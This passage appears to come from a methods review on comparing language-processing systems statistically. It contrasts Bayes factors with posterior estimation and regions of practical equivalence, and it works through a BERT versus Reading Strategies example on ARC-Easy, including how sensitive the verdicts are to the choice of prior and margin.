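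Baskurt and Evans recommend also checking, before seeing any data, whether a prior is biased towards one hypothesis. If BERT's true lead were three points, 63% of tests of this length would give a Bayes factor favouring equality with uniform priors, compared with 29% with a normal prior with a width of five points. Neither figure depends on the actual scores, so authors can calculate both before running the systems.

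### Rehearsing the analysis on simulated data

Schad and colleagues combine such checks into a workflow. The analyst specifies the model and the priors, ideally with a prior predictive check, and then tests the software with the repeated runs and simulation-based calibration described earlier. Further simulations show how much the Bayes factor varies between data sets of the same size. The analyst interprets the Bayes factor from the real data only after these steps. For a yes-or-no decision, the analyst also assigns a value to each kind of right and wrong verdict and uses the simulations to find the threshold with the highest average value.

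Schad and colleagues' own example shows why a plausible-looking prior is not enough. The priors for the agreement-attraction study passed the predictive check, although some simulated reading times were implausibly long. But when the researchers simulated data from H0 and from H1, the true hypothesis had an average posterior probability of only 54% in each case. The priors allowed for so much noise that data from an experiment of this size could hardly distinguish the hypotheses. The real data gave a BF10 of 6.5, above the best threshold of 5. In the simulations, BF10 passed that threshold in 3% of cases without an effect and 4% of cases with one, so with even prior odds, 43% of claimed discoveries would be false.

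They then repeated the simulations with much tighter priors, taken from the study's posterior only as an illustration. The two rates became 5% and 45%, so about one claimed discovery in ten would be false.

We can do the same calculation for a comparison of two systems, using the earlier planning results for 2,376 questions, a disagreement rate of 20%, a width of five points and a threshold of 3. When the systems were equal, the verdict was "equal" in 74% of tests and "different" in 2%. When the gap was drawn from the prior, the verdict was "equal" in 16% of tests and "different" in 66%. With even prior odds, about 3% of "different" verdicts and 18% of "equal" verdicts would be wrong.

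The full workflow takes a lot of computing time for complicated models, so Schad and colleagues suggest running it once for a series of similar studies. Comparing two counts of correct answers takes much less work because the Bayes factor has an exact formula or a good approximation. The software checks are then mostly unnecessary, and the simulations take seconds.

### Choosing the prior after seeing the results

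An author who chooses the prior after seeing the results can often determine the verdict. At a threshold of 3, the verdict on BERT's lead is "undecided" with uniform priors and "different" with a prior width of five points. The choice of prior matters even more for a tie. If both systems had answered 1,679 questions correctly, BF01 would be 1.25 with a width of one point, 3.9 with five points and 30 with uniform priors. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to evaluate language models, identifies cherry-picking priors as a possible misuse and calls for authors to document their priors. Readers can then try other priors, but they still can't tell how many the author tried first.

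Choosing the prior after seeing the results undermines claims of equality more than claims of a difference, at least when the prior is centred on zero. If the systems are equal, a fixed width of five points gives a false verdict of "different" in 2.2% of tests at a threshold of 3. Choosing the most favourable width after each test raises this only to 2.9%, although placing the whole prior on the observed gap would raise it to 14%. If one system is two points better, a width of five points gives a false verdict of "equal" in 21% of tests, while uniform priors give it in 74%. A developer who wants to present a cheaper model as equally good therefore has a strong incentive to choose uniform priors.

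The remedy is to make a dated record of the prior, the hypotheses and the threshold before running the systems. Patra and Jha cite evidence that such commitments change published results. In psychology, 96% of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

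*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) is a good example of such a record, although it uses equivalence tests instead of Bayes factors. The plan fixed the equivalence margin and most of the comparisons before any paired test, and the paper lists what came later, including one added model and the rules for two hypotheses. But the margin was too narrow for the main comparison. The range from −0.02 to +0.02 is 0.04 wide, and the confidence intervals were 0.045 to 0.058 wide, so the test could not have shown equivalence even with an observed difference of zero. A simulation at the planning stage could have revealed this.

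Fixing a prior in advance stops authors from fitting it to the results, but the prior may still be unreasonable. The developer with the cheaper model could commit to uniform priors months ahead and still have a 74% chance of getting the verdict "equal" when that model is two points worse. Readers therefore also need to see why the prior's width was chosen, what leads it predicts, and a curve showing the Bayes factor at other widths.

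### A model paragraph

The paragraph below reports the comparison of BERT and Reading Strategies in this way. Their scores have been public for years, so nobody can now fix a prior before seeing them, and the paragraph must include a sentence disclosing this. For a new evaluation, that sentence would instead give the date of the plan and where to find it.

> BERT answered 1,721 of the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions correctly (72.4%) and Reading Strategies 1,637 (68.9%), a lead of 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.32. We compared H0, that the systems have equal true accuracy, with H1, that the difference has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Under H1, about two-thirds of true gaps are below 5 points, which we consider realistic for systems of the same generation. We chose this prior after the scores were public. BF10 is 7.3, so at a threshold of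 3 we conclude that the systems differ. BF10 is above 3 for all prior widths from 2 to 15 points but never exceeds 8.2 at any width, so the comparison would be undecided at a threshold of 10. With independent uniform priors on the two accuracies, BF10 is 1.2, but under those priors we would expect a lead of over 30 points in half of all tests. If the systems differ, we estimate BERT's lead at 3.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.8). We used a normal approximation and treated the two sets of answers as independent because we did not have the answers to individual questions. If the systems tend to miss the same questions, the evidence for a difference is stronger. The conclusion applies to these two trained systems on questions like those in ARC-Easy, not to the methods used to train them.

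## Posterior probabilities and practical equivalence as an alternative

Authors who can't justify any prior for a Bayes factor can instead estimate the difference between the two systems and report its posterior, a fallback that Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend. The analyst first sets a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences around zero that are too small to matter, such as one percentage point either way. The posterior then gives the probabilities that the first system is better by more than this margin, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the second is better by more than the margin. The main Bayesian guides for machine learning prefer this approach to Bayes factors.

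### The case for estimation

Benavoli and colleagues argued in 2017 for using posterior probabilities instead of p-values. A researcher with a new classifier wants to know how probable it is that the classifier is better, and by how much, and a p-value gives neither. They also considered Bayes factors, and wrote that the choice between Bayes factors and posterior estimation depends on whether it is plausible that the two classifiers perform exactly equally. They think this is never plausible for two different classifiers, so they chose estimation.

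With the prior they use, the posterior probability that the lower-scoring classifier is actually better equals the one-sided p-value from a t-test adjusted for overlapping training sets. They accept this and argue that the new interpretation is what matters. But the region of practical equivalence has a larger effect on the conclusions. In their hepatitis example, the p-value of 0.048 is significant, but almost all of the posterior lies within one point of zero, so they call the classifiers equivalent.

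They then compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, using a margin of one point, and drew a conclusion only when one of the three probabilities exceeded 0.95.

| Significance test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Estimation gave a verdict in 222 of the 540 comparisons and left the other 318 (59%) undecided. Of the 80 verdicts of "equivalent", 42 came from comparing a decision-tree program with a slightly modified version of itself. For the other nine pairs, the verdict was "equivalent" in only 8% of comparisons.

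Williams follows Benavoli and colleagues in the March 2026 review, citing the American Statistical Association's warnings about p-values, including one against basing conclusions on a threshold alone. These are objections to significance tests, and none is specific to Bayes factors.

Most of the review's examples are inconclusive. In one, four classifiers judge whether a mouse is visible in a video. After Williams calibrated their probabilities, all three comparisons with the chosen classifier were inconclusive. In the comparison of a graph neural network with a language model, the result was conclusive for only one of the 11 language pairs.

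### One posterior, two verdicts

With uniform priors and a margin of one point, the posterior calculated earlier gives a probability of 97.2% that BERT is better by more than the margin, 2.7% that the systems are practically equivalent, and 0.03% that Reading Strategies is better by more than the margin. Benavoli et al. and Williams both compare these probabilities with a threshold, usually 0.95. Under this rule, which we call the mass rule, BERT is practically better.

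The psychologist John Kruschke proposed an older rule that uses the narrowest interval containing 95% of the posterior. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, the analyst rejects equality if this interval lies entirely outside the region, accepts practical equivalence if it lies entirely inside, and otherwise remains undecided. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues obtain an interval from 0.94 to 6.12 points. It overlaps the region by 0.06 points, so the interval rule leaves the comparison undecided.

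The rules disagree because they require different probabilities that BERT leads by more than a point. A 95% interval from a bell-shaped posterior leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, so the interval rule requires about 97.5%. The mass rule requires only 95%, which is like using a 90% interval.

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues use the interval rule to reject a claim that their own posterior supports. The claim is that, with a probability of at least 95%, BERT's true accuracy is at least one point higher. They conclude from the overlap that the experiment is not sufficient to support it. But the claim can be checked without an interval, because the posterior directly gives the probability of such a lead, which is 97.2%.

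Their 95% confidence interval should be 0.95 to 6.1 points, almost the same as the posterior interval. They print 1.36 to 5.7 points, which lies entirely above one point and so seems to conflict with the posterior result. That is a 90% interval, because they multiplied the standard error by 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a third rule to check whether simulated behaviour matches observed behaviour. The rule is to accept equivalence when more than 97.5% of the posterior lies inside the region, reject it when less than 2.5% does, and otherwise leave the question undecided. The comparison of BERT and Reading Strategies, with 2.7% inside, would again be undecided.

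*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* recommends keeping the posterior separate from the decision rule, since researchers can agree on the posterior and disagree on the rule. Benavoli and colleagues show how to derive a decision threshold from how bad a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict. If it is 20 times as bad, giving a verdict is the better choice when its probability exceeds 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If it is 40 times as bad, the threshold is 0.975, and BERT falls just short at 0.972. Their calculation treats all wrong verdicts as equally bad. Here, though, nearly all the remaining 2.8% is on practical equivalence, so the most likely mistake is to choose BERT when Reading Strategies is about as good, which would matter little to many users.

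### Choosing the margin

The next table applies both rules to the same posterior at different margins.

| Margin, in points | BERT better by more than the margin | Practically equivalent | Mass rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 1.0% | BERT | BERT |
| 1 | 97.2% | 2.7% | BERT | undecided |
| 2 | 87.7% | 12.3% | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | 65.7% | 34.3% | undecided | undecided |
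| 5 | 13.3% | 86.7% | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | 3.1% | 96.9% | equivalent | undecided |

*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), which compares models that combine several kinds of input, reports a similar shift. As the margin widens from 0.5 to 1 to 2 points, the probability that the CoupledMamba model is better than the paper's baseline falls from 0.64 to 0.30 to 0.04, while the probability of equivalence rises from 0.28 to 0.67 to 0.95. The paper calls its overall conclusions robust to the margin, but for this pair the most probable result changes from "better" to "equivalent".

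Benavoli and colleagues consider a margin of one percentage point reasonable for classifiers, and *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* uses the same margin (0.01) with the 0.95 threshold. Williams adds that the right margin depends on how accurate the systems are. A one-point gain removes a fifth of the errors of a 95% accurate system, but only a twenty-fifth of the errors of a 75% accurate one.

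Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, suggest basing the margin on how much human annotators disagree or on how much error a later processing step can tolerate. When they compared six part-of-speech taggers, they instead matched the margin to the 95% confidence interval so that their results could be compared with an earlier study. They don't recommend this in general. Such a margin shrinks as the test set grows, even though the difference that matters to a user stays the same.

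When the scale of the scores has no obvious meaning, a common default margin is a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. For right-or-wrong answers, Williams adapts this default to the disagreements, treating two systems as practically equivalent if each wins between about 45% and 55% of them. The size of this margin in percentage points depends on how often the systems disagree. On the Danish–English items, they disagreed on 357 of 1,000, so the margin was about 3.6 points. The network led by 3.9 points, and the probability that it was practically better was only 57%. With a margin of one point, that probability is about 94%, still too low to decide.

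*SELU* (2025), a benchmark on software-engineering text, sets the margin to a tenth of Cohen's d for each pair of models. Cohen's d is the observed difference divided by a standard deviation. Read literally, this rule makes the margin grow with the difference it is used to assess.

*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) points out that practical equivalence is not transitive, whatever the margin. With a one-point margin, systems with true accuracies of 70.0% and 70.8% are equivalent, and so are systems at 70.8% and 71.6%, but the first and last differ by 1.6 points and are not equivalent. A developer who repeatedly replaces a model with an "equivalent" one could therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

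### How little the prior matters, and when it does

We recalculated the probability that BERT leads by more than a point under priors that gave very different Bayes factors.

| Prior | BF10 against exact equality | BERT better by over 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) on each accuracy | 0.83 | 97.3% |
| Uniform on each accuracy | 1.2 | 97.2% |
| Beta(9, 3) on each accuracy | 3.1 | 97.2% |
| Normal gap, τ = 50 points | 0.95 | 97.3% |
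| Normal gap, τ = 10 points | 4.4 | 97.1% |
| Normal gap, τ = 5 points | 7.3 | 96.5% |
| Normal gap, τ = 3 points | 8.1 | 94.8% |
| Normal gap, τ = 1 point | 2.9 | 64% |

Between widths of 5 and 50 points, BF10 changes by a factor of almost eight, while the probability changes by less than one percentage point. A wide prior is nearly flat over the gaps that fit the data, so widening it further lowers its density at all of those gaps by about the same factor. That factor cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to total 1, but not in BF10, because widening H1's prior leaves H0 unchanged.

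Narrow priors affect the posterior. When the prior width falls below about 3.1 points, the mass rule no longer leads to a decision for BERT. Someone who sees the two systems as closely related could plausibly choose a prior that narrow, so the decision is robust to the prior only when the prior is fairly wide.

A stable posterior probability can also make it hard to see how much of it came from the prior. The earlier interval comparison showed that uniform priors give practical equivalence almost no probability before the test.

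### Showing that two systems are equivalent

In the earlier example, where both systems gave 1,679 correct answers, uniform priors produced a BF01 of about 30. The probability that the true gap is under one point would be only 55%, because the standard error is 1.32 points. With these priors and a test of this length, no pair of scores near 71% could lead to a verdict of "equivalent". A developer who wants to present a cheap model as equally good therefore gains nothing from a wide prior if readers ask for this probability instead of the Bayes factor.

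However, a narrow prior can determine the conclusion almost by itself. With a prior width of half a point, the probability of practical equivalence is 97% after the same tied scores, but it was already 95% before the test. Authors should therefore report the prior probability of practical equivalence next to the posterior one, so that readers can see how much the data contributed, which the interval Bayes factor measures.

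Long tests make equivalence verdicts possible. If two equal systems disagree on 20% of questions, the mass rule with a wide prior and a one-point margin needs about 17,000 questions for an 80% chance of returning "equivalent". To support exact equality, the Bayes factor with a prior width of five points needs about 3,500 questions at a threshold of 3 and 41,000 at a threshold of 10.

The difference in caution comes partly from where the thresholds are set. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021), a reply to a study that compared methods for establishing equivalence, shows that Bayes factors, the interval rule and frequentist equivalence tests can reproduce one another's decisions almost exactly if the analyst adjusts their settings. If one method detects equivalence more often than another in a simulation, the only reason may therefore be that its threshold was more lenient.

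### What estimation leaves out

The main objection to estimation is that a posterior calculated under H1 gives exact equality a probability of zero whatever the data, so it can't test whether moving a model to new server software left its accuracy unchanged. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) describes the opposing view, that tests of exact hypotheses are unsuitable in many realistic settings, but it also mentions cases in which an exact hypothesis makes sense, such as a proposed law of physics.

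*With Bayesian estimation one can get all that Bayes factors offer* replies that estimation can include exact equality through a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts some probability on a difference of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab). The posterior then gives both the probability of equality and the likely size of any difference, which is more informative than a Bayes factor alone.

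The reply is correct, but accepting it means losing the robustness that made estimation attractive. If we put half the prior on exact equality and use uniform priors for the rest, the probability that BERT leads by more than a point falls from 97.2% to 53%. If the rest of the prior is instead five points wide, the probability is 85%. Both results are undecided under the mass rule, and they differ because of the prior's width, which also changes the Bayes factor.

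Benavoli and colleagues would answer that the spike should not be used to compare two different classifiers. That is reasonable for BERT and Reading Strategies, but rejecting exact equality does not justify a prior that makes near-equality improbable. As Berger and Delampady argued, the spike can approximate a narrow range around zero, so someone who gives even odds to a gap below a tenth of a point would reach nearly the same conclusions as someone who uses the spike.

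The other objection is that the margin is as much a choice as the prior width, but the margin is easier to discuss. A user who knows no statistics can say what loss of accuracy would be acceptable, while choosing the prior width requires a judgement about how far apart such systems usually are. The effect of the margin is also easier to report, because a table like the one above lets readers pick their own margin. Posterior probabilities are usually more useful for choosing between two systems built by different teams. A Bayes factor adds useful information when exact equality is a serious possibility, or when readers want to know how much the data should change the beliefs of someone who already expects a tie.

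### Recent frameworks for language models

Two frameworks from late 2025 estimate posteriors for language models without using Bayes factors to compare them. Both focus on the variation between repeated answers and treat the questions as fixed, so their intervals leave out the sampling error from the choice of questions.

*Don't Pass@k*, from October 2025, calculates a posterior for a model's average score over repeated attempts at each question. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in the ranking took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

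The framework gives neighbouring models the same rank when it can't separate them. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 20 models shared 11 ranks after 80 attempts per question. A shared rank means the comparison is undecided, because the framework sets no region of practical equivalence. Since it compares only neighbours, the first and last of five models that share a rank may still be clearly different.

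*Don't Pass@k* also describes two decision rules that can give different results. Under the first, a model wins only if the two models' intervals do not overlap. Under the second, it wins if the difference is at least 1.645 standard errors. In our example, the 95% intervals are 70.6% to 74.2% for BERT and 67.0% to 70.8% for Reading Strategies. These overlap, so neither model wins under the first rule. The difference is 2.68 standard errors, so BERT wins under the second.

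Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own posterior and use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. On 27 questions from GAIA, a test of web-searching assistants, a single run gave an estimated success rate of 63%, but the posterior from repeated runs was centred on 54%. In a simulated comparison of two systems, choosing prompts this way identified the better system in 84% of simulation runs, compared with 73% when the same budget was spread evenly.

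They also compared two OpenAI models on 80 conversation prompts. On average, a judge preferred each model about half the time, but its preference varied by prompt. The posterior probability that the judge would prefer the first model was above 75% on 23 prompts, and the same was true for the second model on about 20 others. A developer who treated the models as practically equivalent because their averages matched, and swapped one for the other, would get noticeably different answers on about half of the prompts.
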